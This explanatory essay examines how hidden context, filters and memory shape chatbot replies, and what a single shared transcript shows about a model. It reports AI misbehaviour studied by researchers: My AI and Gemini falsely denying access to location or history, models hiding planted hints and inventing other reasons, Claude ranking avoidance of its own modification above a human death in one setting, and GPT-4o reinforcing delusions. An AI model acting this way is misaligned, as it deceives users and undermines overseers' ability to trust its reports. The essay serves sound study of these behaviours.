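In 2025 users complained of the opposite. They said that during long, friendly collaborations Claude abruptly turned cold, picked holes in their ideas or began to hint that they were unwell. An essay in UX Magazine blamed the reminder and listed its supposed instructions, such as to stop acknowledging ideas as valuable and to scan users for symptoms of mental illness. The copy that users circulated is milder, at least on praise. It tells Claude not to *begin* a reply by calling an idea good, great or fascinating, so Claude can still say so later.

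Several pieces of evidence link the change in tone to this text. UX Magazine reports that the reminder appeared in Claude's displayed thinking, so some users could see it arrive just as the tone changed. The instructions also closely match the complaints. Anthropic has since confirmed in its prompts that a reminder with this name exists and is added to the end of the user's message. The first sentence of the circulated copy, about wellbeing and self-destructive behaviour, is nearly identical to one in the Opus 5 prompt, so the copy is probably genuine.

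Chat length seems a less likely cause. When Jain and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a long history with a user, it became very slightly more sycophantic, not colder.

Still, nobody in these accounts took the same long chats and generated the next reply many times with and without the reminder, which would settle whether it changed the replies. Some of the reminder's content wasn't new, since the system prompt for Opus 4.1 already had the rule against opening with praise. Repeating a rule directly after the latest message could easily give it more weight, but how much more is a guess. Some of the users may also have received criticism that their ideas deserved.

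It is easy to blame the reminder for behaviour that may come partly from training. A similar complaint in 2026 was that Claude kept telling people to drink water and go to sleep, sometimes at 8:30 in the morning. Noqta attributes this to the wellbeing rules in the system prompt and to the long-conversation reminder, which repeats them. But it also quotes Sam McAllister of Anthropic, who called the behaviour "a bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models. His comment suggests that training is a cause, since Anthropic could edit a reminder without waiting for a new model, though the prompt and reminder could also contribute. Codependent AI reports that users began receiving long-conversation reminders again that year, but a chatbot narrates the post and describes its own input, so the post is a poor source on how the app works.

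An app can also remove text from the context. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's older thinking once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the app kept clearing it at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Users complained about quality for two months. The problems they noticed were real, but Willison (2026) writes that three faults in the tool, including this one, caused them, and that the models were not to blame.

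### Filters that delete or replace a reply

A filter is software outside the model that checks text and stops the app from displaying it. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers to detect replies that go against the model's safety training and blocks them automatically, with stronger protections for minors and people who aren't logged in. Claude's classifiers can interrupt a reply that has already begun.

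In the best-known example, users found in late November 2024 that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would start a sentence, stop at the name, and display an error message saying it was unable to produce a response. Theories spread quickly, including one that a member of the Rothschild family with a similar name had arranged to have his name removed from the model. OpenAI then explained that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again.

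A few other names continued to cause the same error. They included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a scandal. OpenAI didn't give a reason for each name, but a crude filter against repeating such falsehoods would explain these two. Ars Technica reported that the names caused no problems over the API, so the model could write them. It hadn't made the decision to "refuse" that people asked it to explain.

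DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, offers a clearer comparison because it publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone with enough computing power can run the models without DeepSeek's app. When the app became popular in January 2025, users saw it write several paragraphs on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. It then replaced them with a short apology that the subject was beyond its scope and suggested another topic.

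Reporters at Wired put questions to DeepSeek's R1 model in the app, on another company's servers and on their own computer. Only the app erased replies, so the erasures came from a filter. People who posted the apology as proof of censorship were right that DeepSeek was censoring the reply, but the model had written an answer before the filter erased it. Outside the app, the model still sometimes declined to answer or gave the Chinese government's view. That must have come from training, so people who concluded that the downloaded model was uncensored were wrong.

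If the app and a laptop give different answers, part of the reason may be that they are running different models. The full R1 is far too large for an ordinary computer, and the small versions that most people run at home are other companies' models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

In a screenshot, a filter's message is hard to tell from a model's refusal because the app puts it where the model's reply would go. The message is often in the first person and begins with "Sorry", as a model's own refusal might. If the filter erases a half-written answer, only a screen recording or a screenshot taken before the erasure would preserve the text. Anthropic says that when its classifiers block a harmless request, users experience this as the model refusing.

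A block is especially easy to mistake for the model's own refusal when the request is about the model. On Opus 5, a classifier separate from Claude blocks requests to repeat Claude's reasoning word for word, because a competitor could use the reasoning to train a model. If someone asks for Claude's "real thoughts" and posts the blocked request, it could look as though Claude was hiding something, even though the classifier stopped the request.

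## Can the model say what shaped its reply?

When a reply looks odd, many users ask the model why it wrote that, then post the answer as proof. These answers are weak evidence, although some turn out to be right.

Suppose the bakery user asks why the app told them to resign. The app sends the whole context again, now including the enthusiastic yes, and the model writes new text. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on such explanations, describes this as a separate computation. It may not draw on whatever produced the first reply, and the model may instead work out a likely reason from the reply itself. It might answer that the user's savings would cover the rent for a while, which would sound sensible whether or not the request for encouragement had changed the advice.

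### Quoting the context and explaining a reply

A model can report what its context contains more reliably than it can explain its reply, because copying text is a much easier task. After extracting ChatGPT's search instructions in November 2024, Willison wrote that in his experience models don't hallucinate their system prompts. That is a little too confident, given the memory wipes that ChatGPT invented for Rehberger. But Claude Fable 5.1 could apparently read the prompt blocks it described to Willison, which Anthropic hadn't published.

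Willison trusts Claude less when the task calls for judgement. He had Fable 5.1 build a system that tracks changes to Anthropic's prompts, but he had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, summarise them. He chose Luna partly because it was cheap, but mainly because Claude's own system prompt might affect its opinion of the material.

ChatGPT was probably right to attribute the Half Moon Bay sign to memory. But when Willison asked how to opt out of the memory feature, ChatGPT couldn't tell him, and he had to find the settings himself. The app had given the model pages of information about his interests, but apparently no instructions for using the app.

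### Grok's changing story

Within about a day in May 2025, Grok gave several explanations for its replies about "white genocide". On Wednesday 14 May, someone on X asked it whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) quotes the reply, in which Grok said, without being asked about it, that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real". VentureBeat reported that when another user asked directly about the off-topic replies, Grok answered that its creators at xAI had given it this instruction, and that the instruction conflicted with its design to provide truthful answers.

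Grok's account had changed by Thursday morning, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed Grok to discuss the subject, its answer began with "No" and denied any programming to promote "harmful ideologies", as quoted in Gonzales's *Musk's xAI Blames 'White Genocide' Comments From Grok Chatbot on Internal Tampering* (2025). Grok gave another account in Straight Arrow News' *Musk's Grok giving unsolicited comments about 'white genocide' in South Africa*, blaming a technical glitch and "a misalignment in my training data".

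xAI's statement about an unauthorised prompt change supports the Wednesday version in outline, though the company never confirmed the wording. The added text was probably still in Grok's context on Wednesday and gone by Thursday. If so, Grok was first describing an instruction it could read and later guessing about one it couldn't. The explanation about training data could only have been a guess, since a model can't inspect the data it learned from.

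Some of the press took Grok's statements about itself as evidence. Vice wrote that Grok "knows it's being told to lie, and it doesn't want to". Vice was roughly right about the instruction, but the reluctance is harder to believe. A model that has learned about the court rulings on South Africa can easily point out that an instruction contradicts them, whether or not it is reluctant to follow it. VentureBeat was more careful and warned readers not to rely on anything Grok said about itself without other records.

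### Denying knowledge of a user's location

A model can also deny having information that is in its context. The best-documented case is My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat offered to all its users in April 2023. David An, a student and software developer, extracted its instructions, which included the user's city, the local time, and a rule against mentioning the location unless it was particularly relevant. Whenever An asked My AI whether it knew where he was, it said it had no access to his location. In screenshots that spread on Twitter, it made the same denial to another user and then named the nearest McDonald's. In *Snap's 'My AI' chatbot tells users it doesn't know their location*, Kahn and Robison (2023) report similar results from their own tests.

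Kahn and Robison write that Snap seems to have instructed the chatbot to deny having the user's location. But the line they quote only discourages mentioning it. The model may have turned that instruction into a denial, or it may have learned in training that chatbots usually can't tell where people are. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher they interviewed, objected to calling the denials lies, since lying requires intent. Within a week, Snap (2023) had changed My AI to make clear when it had a user's location and when it didn't.

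Meta's assistant produced a similar exchange. According to 80 Level, it gave a user the address of a McDonald's right beside them, then called this a "coincidence" and a "lucky guess". The published evidence is one user's screenshots, so it is weaker than the evidence on Snap.

A model's denial that it has some information can be accurate even when the app has that information. In 2024, Willison typed just "weather" into ChatGPT and got the forecast for his own town, apparently because the search feature could use his internet address. The model may not have received his location until the search results arrived, so the reply "I don't know where you are" could have been accurate before then. This explanation is uncertain, because another user got ChatGPT to print session details that included a French town and an internet address. Willison never found out why the two cases differed.

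Pressing a model to explain its reply may only produce more guesses. In a forum post, *How does ChatGPT know my location?*, a user describes submitting a video transcript for a summary and getting recommendations for vegan restaurants in their city instead. ChatGPT's first explanation was that the user had asked for restaurants. When the user corrected it, it called the recommendations a bug. Nobody else has confirmed this report.

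### Experiments with a planted cause

In these cases, outsiders had to infer the true cause. Researchers can avoid this by planting a cause themselves and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to what users do. The researchers tested three reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They asked for lists, such as one of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave Einstein out, either for a plausible reason (pseudoscientists had misused his name) or for an extreme one (hatred of humans). Einstein and the other expected answers disappeared from most of the lists. Finally, the researchers asked the model why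 it hadn't mentioned him.

| Model | Admitted the extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

In the other cases, the models typically gave respectable reasons unrelated to the planted one, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The rates may be somewhat too low because they may count replies in which the model ignored the hint and so had nothing to admit. The paper states in one place that the researchers asked the question only when the model had followed the hint, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 hinted replies. DeepSeek-R1 ignored 26% of the extreme hints and 44% of the plausible ones. The planted text was also in the model's own reasoning, an unusual place for hidden context. In a small side test, the researchers put the same hint in the user's message, and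 the model attributed the omission to the user's request.

In a more common design, researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models with downloadable weights, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended heavily on the type of hint.

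| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in a previous conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The hint about a previous conversation is the most like memory, and the models acknowledged it least often.

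The models also mentioned the hint much more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. By a rougher keyword count, it appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement, which goes further than the evidence. The prompt asked the model to select an answer, not to list its influences, which people answering multiple-choice questions don't usually do either. Still, a screenshot of the final answer alone would usually have shown no sign of the hint.

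### Preferences found in email and notes

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, moved beyond hints about exam answers and tested a situation closer to a chat app that has read the user's email. They gave 15 models with downloadable weights a question on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings from a profile, emails, Slack messages, personal notes or browsing history. They placed identical text either in the user's message or in a tool output, then looked for replies that followed the user's preference.

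All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the reply when the evidence came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it. Chat apps often receive material from connected accounts as raw text in a tool output.

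Asking the model to be open about its sources didn't reliably help. Gema and colleagues added an instruction to attribute every relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer. They looked at how often models tailored answers to a preference without saying so, and compared preferences in tool outputs with those in the user's message. With the instruction, the gap between the two narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

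Even with the whole transcript, a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had trouble identifying tailored replies. Its scores for signs of tailoring would rank a tailored reply above an untailored one a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the reasoning raised this by less than two percentage points.

The study is limited because the researchers wrote the tool call themselves instead of letting the model choose it, and because an automated judge decided what counted as recording a decision. A second judge gave different rates but found the same pattern.

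### Do newer models do better?

There is some evidence that newer models acknowledge hints more often than older ones. In Young's test, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints 89.9% of the time, against 74.8% for the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B did so 68.3% of the time, against 56.3% for the older QwQ-32B. Under a second scoring method, the newer model also scored higher in both pairs. But two pairs are a small sample, and a model's size was almost no help in predicting how often it acknowledged hints.

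Comparing rates from different studies is riskier. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1, nominally the same model, is nearly twice as high. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model. Even on identical replies, Young's two scoring methods produced acknowledgement rates of 68.3% and 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B.

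*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models explain their decisions by proposing an edit to the input that should change the decision. The researchers then checked each explanation by testing whether the edit worked. Larger models did better. Prompting the models to base the edit on a rationale made the explanations look more like human ones but less accurate.

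*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age, then revealed the correct answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. The explanations blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, but it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence when it judged the texts blind. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its guess. That may be right, but the DeepSeek result doesn't establish it, because if a model is badly biased, an explanation that admits bias may be accurate.

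Most of the planted-cause experiments used models with downloadable weights, partly because the makers of closed models don't publish the models' full reasoning. Those experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence about the current models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the reasoning can still be faithful. An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly. *What Would Falsify It?* adds that a transcript can't show whether the model used the unmentioned cause while writing its explanation, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activity.

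In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, the reasoning it wrote next sometimes used invented facts to support the answer, and sometimes used true facts from which the answer didn't follow. In those cases, the written reasoning was at least partly a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

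### What the app's own displays add

A display that software produces from its own records doesn't have these weaknesses. Readers who opened Willison's shared Grok chat saw the search for Musk's posts that had actually run, not Grok's later account of it.

ChatGPT's "Sources" list, which can also include saved memories and custom instructions, is harder to assess. Users can open an item and mark it as relevant or not. OpenAI doesn't explain how ChatGPT compiles the list. If the app lists whatever it gave the model, an entry shows that the model received the item but not that the item changed the reply. If a model picks the entries, the list may be another plausible guess about what shaped the reply.

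OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor, so a missing entry is also weak evidence that something didn't affect the reply. In the bakery chat, the list might include the note about the hospital but omit the request for encouragement, and the user would then probably attribute the enthusiastic yes to memory. An empty list is even weaker evidence that no hidden context shaped the reply, because the list covers personal context but not the system prompt or a reminder.

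Displayed reasoning can sometimes expose a false denial. In *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data*, JakaJancar describes asking Gemini a basic programming question. The answer mentioned the developer's past use of a tool called Alembic. Gemini denied having access to that history, but the text under "Show thinking" referred to it. This comes from a brief summary of one person's experience, and displayed reasoning can also be wrong. But if the developer hadn't mentioned Alembic in that chat, its appearance in the reply is evidence of hidden context that outweighs Gemini's denial.

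## How much does one transcript show about the model itself?

Someone who posts a striking reply usually wants to show what the model is like in general. Whether the post can show this depends on how likely the reply was and what people mean by "the model itself".

A reply depends partly on chance. The model gives each possible next token a probability, software picks one of the likely ones, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over the next token given all the tokens so far. In the paper's account of a chatbot, those tokens include a prompt "invisibly prepended" to the conversation.

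The same idea applies to whole replies. A reply *r* is one draw from P(r | v, h, m), the probability of each possible reply given the visible text *v*, the hidden context *h* and the model *m*. A transcript contains only *v* and *r*, but the claim in the post is usually about *m*, and the reader has to infer it from a single draw without knowing *h*.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the role of chance with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks some yes-or-no questions, then gives up, and the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. This happens because the chatbot never chose an object beforehand, though a screenshot of the first reply would look like proof that it had.

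Chance matters more for some questions than for others. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each test question five times. In the apps, two runs of a question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time. Other answers are much less stable. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on psychological research with models, cites work by Oh and Demberg in which trivial changes to a prompt could make models change their answers over 70% of the time.

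### An invented example

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chat app whether to leave a steady job and open a bakery. (The numbers here are invented.) Of these people, 500 have custom instructions or memories that favour bold plans, and half of them get a striking reply, such as advice to resign the same day. The other 9,500 have ordinary settings, and 1% of them get such a reply. The table compares this model with one that gives a striking reply to 20% of ordinary users.

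| | Ordinary rate of 1% | Ordinary rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Striking replies from the 500 unusual setups | 250 | 250 |
| Striking replies from the 9,500 ordinary setups | 95 | 1,900 |
| Share of striking replies from unusual setups | 72% | 12% |
| Unremarkable replies | 9,655 | 7,850 |

A reader who blames the hidden context for a shared reply will usually be right if the ordinary rate is 1%, but usually wrong if it is 20%, which would mean the model gives reckless advice to one ordinary user in five. The two explanations are equally likely at a rate of about 2.6%, where each group produces 250 striking replies. The reader can't judge the post without knowing the ordinary rate, which the post doesn't include.

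People tend to share only surprising replies, which hides that rate. At 1%, 9,655 people got an unremarkable answer and had no reason to post it. If one in ten people with a striking reply shares it, there will be about 35 posts at the 1% rate and 215 at the 20% rate. Either number would look like a pattern to someone scrolling past, and a reader who has seen three posts can't tell which rate produced them.

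A striking reply shared by a user picked at random would be decent evidence for the higher rate, because it is about six times as likely at that rate (21.5% of all users, against 3.45%). A post that reached the reader *because* it was striking is much weaker evidence, since such posts would exist at either rate.

With enough users, even very rare replies appear daily. Wang and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic at billions of prompts a day. A reply with a one-in-a-million chance would appear about a thousand times in every billion prompts.

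Many screenshots of biased replies and a low overall rate of bias can therefore both be accurate. The Decoder reports OpenAI's finding that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed political bias, which could still mean up to 100,000 biased replies in every billion. The rate is presumably higher among political conversations, since most chats have nothing to do with politics. OpenAI also used its own definition of bias, developed mainly for American English, and other people might count differently. But OpenAI knew how many responses it had checked, while a collection of screenshots doesn't show how many conversations it was drawn from.

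The 72% figure also assumes that everyone who gets a striking reply is equally likely to share it. People who remember writing the instruction may not be surprised by the result. If they share half as often as everyone else, the figure falls to 57%. People who have spent months with a persona like Nova may be more eager to share than average, and if the unusual group shares twice as often as everyone else, the figure rises to 84%.

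Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying he received "hundreds of emails" from people who had talked to a language model over a long period. But people whose long chats produced nothing remarkable had little reason to write to him about them.

A user can also keep regenerating a reply until a striking one comes up. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing one, twenty attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one, and the screenshot will show only that reply.

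Even a reader who knew all these rates would have to decide which one describes the model. In the bakery example, the rate is 1% for people with ordinary settings and 3.45% for all 10,000 users. It might differ from both with no hidden context.

### The model with nothing added

Some researchers remove the surrounding context and treat what is left as the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example by Mazeika and colleagues, who asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The choices were consistent enough for Mazeika's team to conclude that models develop coherent values of their own. The pattern held after translation into seven languages and when unrelated text came before the question.

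Testing models without their apps' instructions gives every model the same input and separates what a model learned in training from what the app's maker wrote. For example, Grok's answers became much more neutral when the New York Times ran it without xAI's editorial instructions.

Comparisons between models are unreliable when only some of them have a system prompt. In November 2025, Anthropic published an evaluation of political even-handedness in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and GPT-5 scored 89%. According to AI News' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness*, Anthropic cautioned that it had tested GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had rewritten Claude's prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions. If Claude had that prompt during the test, some of its five-point lead may be due to the prompt.

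Trhlik and colleagues found that a bare question is also a kind of context. They asked five models to choose between countries (for example, which has better "vibes" or is more democratic) and between outcomes such as saving a life or receiving money. The models answered either with no setting or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

With no setting, all five models favoured the richer countries of the Global North more than they did on average across the settings. Their reasoning was also formal and heavily hedged, much as it was in the school essays. So the version with no setting wasn't a neutral midpoint among the others.

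Asking models a bare question, with no added context, gives a fixed reference point for comparing them, even if most conversations include other context. But it is a mistake to treat the answer as what a model "really" thinks.

### The product people use

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* for testing models in conditions as close as possible to real use. On this view, a study of how ChatGPT affects its users should test ChatGPT itself, with its system prompt and filters.

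Their study used 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in the ChatGPT app and over the API. Another model played a user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of mania or psychosis, or was developing a pseudoscientific idea. GPT-4o's harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, were nearly twice as intense over the API as in the app, where it also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5, by contrast, behaved somewhat worse in the app. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results to find out what users experience.

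Wang and colleagues found gaps between the apps and the API on more ordinary tests. With memory off and a new chat for every question, seven systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points lower in the apps. The gap was much larger for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a sycophancy test that presents two versions of a personal conflict with the moral roles reversed. Haiku sided with the user in both versions about 28 points more often in the app. On a test of common-sense reading, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku by 5.1 points over the API but lost by 0.7 in the app, so which model does better can depend on where they are tested.

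Pasting a leaked system prompt into the API doesn't recreate the app. Adding circulated copies of the apps' prompts to the API requests reduced the average size of the accuracy gap only from 6.5 points to 6.4, even though the system prompt is the obvious explanation for the gap. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they cover fewer systems and count gaps in either direction.) The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies may have been running slightly different models in the app and the API.

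In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), researchers gave seven models psychological questionnaires inside and outside the app. The models scored as more hostile in the app, although the researchers had thought it might have stronger safety restrictions.

On 8 July 2025, the default version of Grok on X praised Hitler. If we define the model by its product, then Grok's character changed for sixteen hours and changed back, while the underlying model stayed the same. That definition is useful for discussing what xAI released and should answer for, but it is a poor way to predict what the same model will do in someone else's product.

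The default product is also hard to define. Kirgis et al. and Wang et al. used clean accounts, but when someone has used ChatGPT for two years, its memory is full of details about them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* aims to measure bias in realistic ChatGPT conversations but excludes behaviour tied to web search, which many real conversations use.

### A range across contexts

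Other writers doubt that there is a character to find once the context is gone. Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, whose part develops as the scene goes on, and write that the underlying model has no "true authentic voice". They accept that when users get threats or abuse out of a chatbot, this shows what characters the model can produce, but deny that it reveals a hidden self with its own agenda.

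They were writing mainly about base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that makes a chatbot friendly and helpful. Their argument is weaker for the models behind today's apps, because that training is meant to make one character much more likely than the rest.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers also separates the model from what the user talks to, which he proposes is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. On that view, a transcript can be good evidence about the entity in that conversation but little evidence about entities in other people's chats.

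Trhlik and colleagues have the best evidence for describing a model by its range of behavior. They found that the setting changed the models' choices far more than rewording or randomness did. In Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, changing the setting made a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording and 5% for changing the level of randomness.

Trhlik and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five settings, and their results show how misleading one transcript could be. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's own modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. A genuine screenshot from the essay would look like proof that Claude values its own survival over human life, but it would show only the most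 extreme of the five settings. The researchers can't say whether the setting changed Claude's preferences or only its guess about what a school essay should argue.

The models ranked the 50 outcomes similarly across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They consistently put saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above debt. Although 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two settings, the changes were mostly in the finer ordering.

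A user can get almost any chatbot to play a villain, so a list of everything a model *could* write would look much the same for every model. Describing a particular model also requires knowing how often a behaviour appears in contexts that people actually use and that don't ask for it.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), William Fleeson found in 2001 that one person's behaviour often varies more from moment to moment than average behaviour varies between people. Fleeson kept the idea of personality by treating it as a distribution of behaviour. An outgoing person is sometimes quiet, but less often than a shy person. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) describes a later version of this theory, in which a trait is a spread of states around a stable level. Applied to models, this means that a model can behave differently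 across contexts and still have a character, and that one transcript is only a small sample of its behaviour.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah take a middle position in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters in its first stage of training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The context can still move the model away from this character. They cite work by Lu and colleagues in which some conversations, including emotional ones, moved a model's internal activity away from the region associated with the Assistant, and its behaviour changed too.

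If they are right, a dull transcript is better evidence about the Assistant than a bizarre one from the end of a long, emotional chat. How firmly training fixes the character is unsettled. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* describes a stage at which the identity becomes hard-coded and no longer depends on the context. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist has the impression that newer assistants have less coherent personas than older ones. If that impression is correct, a single transcript shows less about a model now than it did a few years ago.

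### Hidden context as an excuse

Readers who have learned about hidden context can make the opposite mistake and dismiss transcripts too easily. Almost any embarrassing transcript might have had strange instructions behind it, so people can always defend a model by saying "you don't know what was in the prompt", which is very convenient for companies.

The defence works only if the unusual setup is reasonably common. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 bakery users had instructions that favoured bold plans. They would get about 5 striking replies, while everyone else would get about 100 at the 1% rate. Hidden context would then explain roughly one shared post in twenty.

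In the summer of 2025, reports of "spirals of delusion" described people whose long conversations with chatbots had fed their delusions. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o in the app with new accounts and temporary chats. This excluded memories and custom instructions built up over months, which were a plausible explanation for the reported cases. GPT-4o still showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. In a conversation about a vaccine conspiracy, it offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo and then a fake internal denial. The behaviour was even stronger over the API, so ChatGPT's system prompt can't have been the main cause either.

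The visible text contributed, because the simulated user kept pushing for 20 turns. Memory may also have made the real cases worse, as Kirgis and colleagues suspect, although they couldn't test this. Even so, the transcripts provided some evidence about GPT-4o itself.

A trait that appears in many different contexts belongs to the model. Marks and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that Gemini models have expressed extreme distress over difficult coding tasks. The instructions for a video game and a programming tool would normally be very different, so a single prompt is unlikely to explain both. In both situations, the model was struggling. The trait is therefore a tendency to express distress when things go badly, and it belongs to the model even though it needs a trigger, just as a person can have a short temper but be calm most of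 the day.

Even when hidden context caused a reply, the model's reaction to that context can be worth knowing about. In Cahyono's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-6 Luna had the same memory, that the user prefers short answers. Gemini left out critical facts about five times as often, and the memory can't explain that difference because both models had it.

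## How can a shared conversation be checked?

The easiest check is to ask the sharer for more information. A link to the whole chat is harder to fake than a screenshot because the app maker hosts the page. The sharer can also open the settings and report their custom instructions, their chosen personality, and whether memory, search or any connected account was on. With the model's name and the date of the chat, a reader can look up that day's system prompt, if the company publishes it, and find out whether the app was malfunctioning at the time.

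The sharer's answers depend on their honesty and attention, and even a careful sharer can't supply the system prompt. Asking the model why it wrote the reply is as easy as asking the sharer, but the model's answer may only be a guess.

### Temporary chats and second accounts

The next check is to run the question again with the personal context removed. In ChatGPT, the easiest way is a temporary chat, which stays out of the user's history. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the user must choose between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message and can't change it afterwards. Only "Unpersonalized" turns off memory, custom instructions and plugins, which a personalized temporary chat can still use.

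Neither setting creates new memories, so the sharer can use "Personalized" to repeat the original setup many times. In ordinary chats with memory on, the tenth attempt might draw on the first nine. If the bakery user ran the question ten times in each setting and got the advice to resign only in the personalized chats, memory, custom instructions or a plugin probably caused that advice. Turning these off one at a time would help show which. Willison's photo of his dog needed this kind of comparison.

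An unpersonalized chat still includes the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any search results. OpenAI also reserves the right to use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. A cautious reply in a chat about self-harm could therefore reflect something the user wrote weeks earlier, even with personalization off.

Tests run in temporary chats before late August 2026 may have included personal context. OpenAI then added a choice of whether a temporary chat uses that context, and Notebookcheck found the option on a free account in Germany on 29 August. *Temporary chats on the ChatGPT macOS app*, an earlier OpenAI help page, describes a "blank slate" without memories but adds that ChatGPT will still follow any custom instructions. If someone reran a prompt under that rule and got the same strange reply, their own instructions could still have caused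 it.

Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which then follows the account's settings. If the user saves an unpersonalized chat and keeps typing, the later replies may draw on memory even though the earlier ones couldn't.

A second account removes the sharer's history more thoroughly. It may also reveal whether the company has put the first account in a test group that gets a different version of the app. Wang and colleagues tested for this by putting 200 questions about social bias to three accounts at each company. ChatGPT's accuracy was 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8% on its three accounts, and none of the differences at any company was statistically significant. But these were new accounts on matching plans. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared API calls with real users' logged-in sessions in ChatGPT and Gemini, and found that the same prompts got different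 answers.

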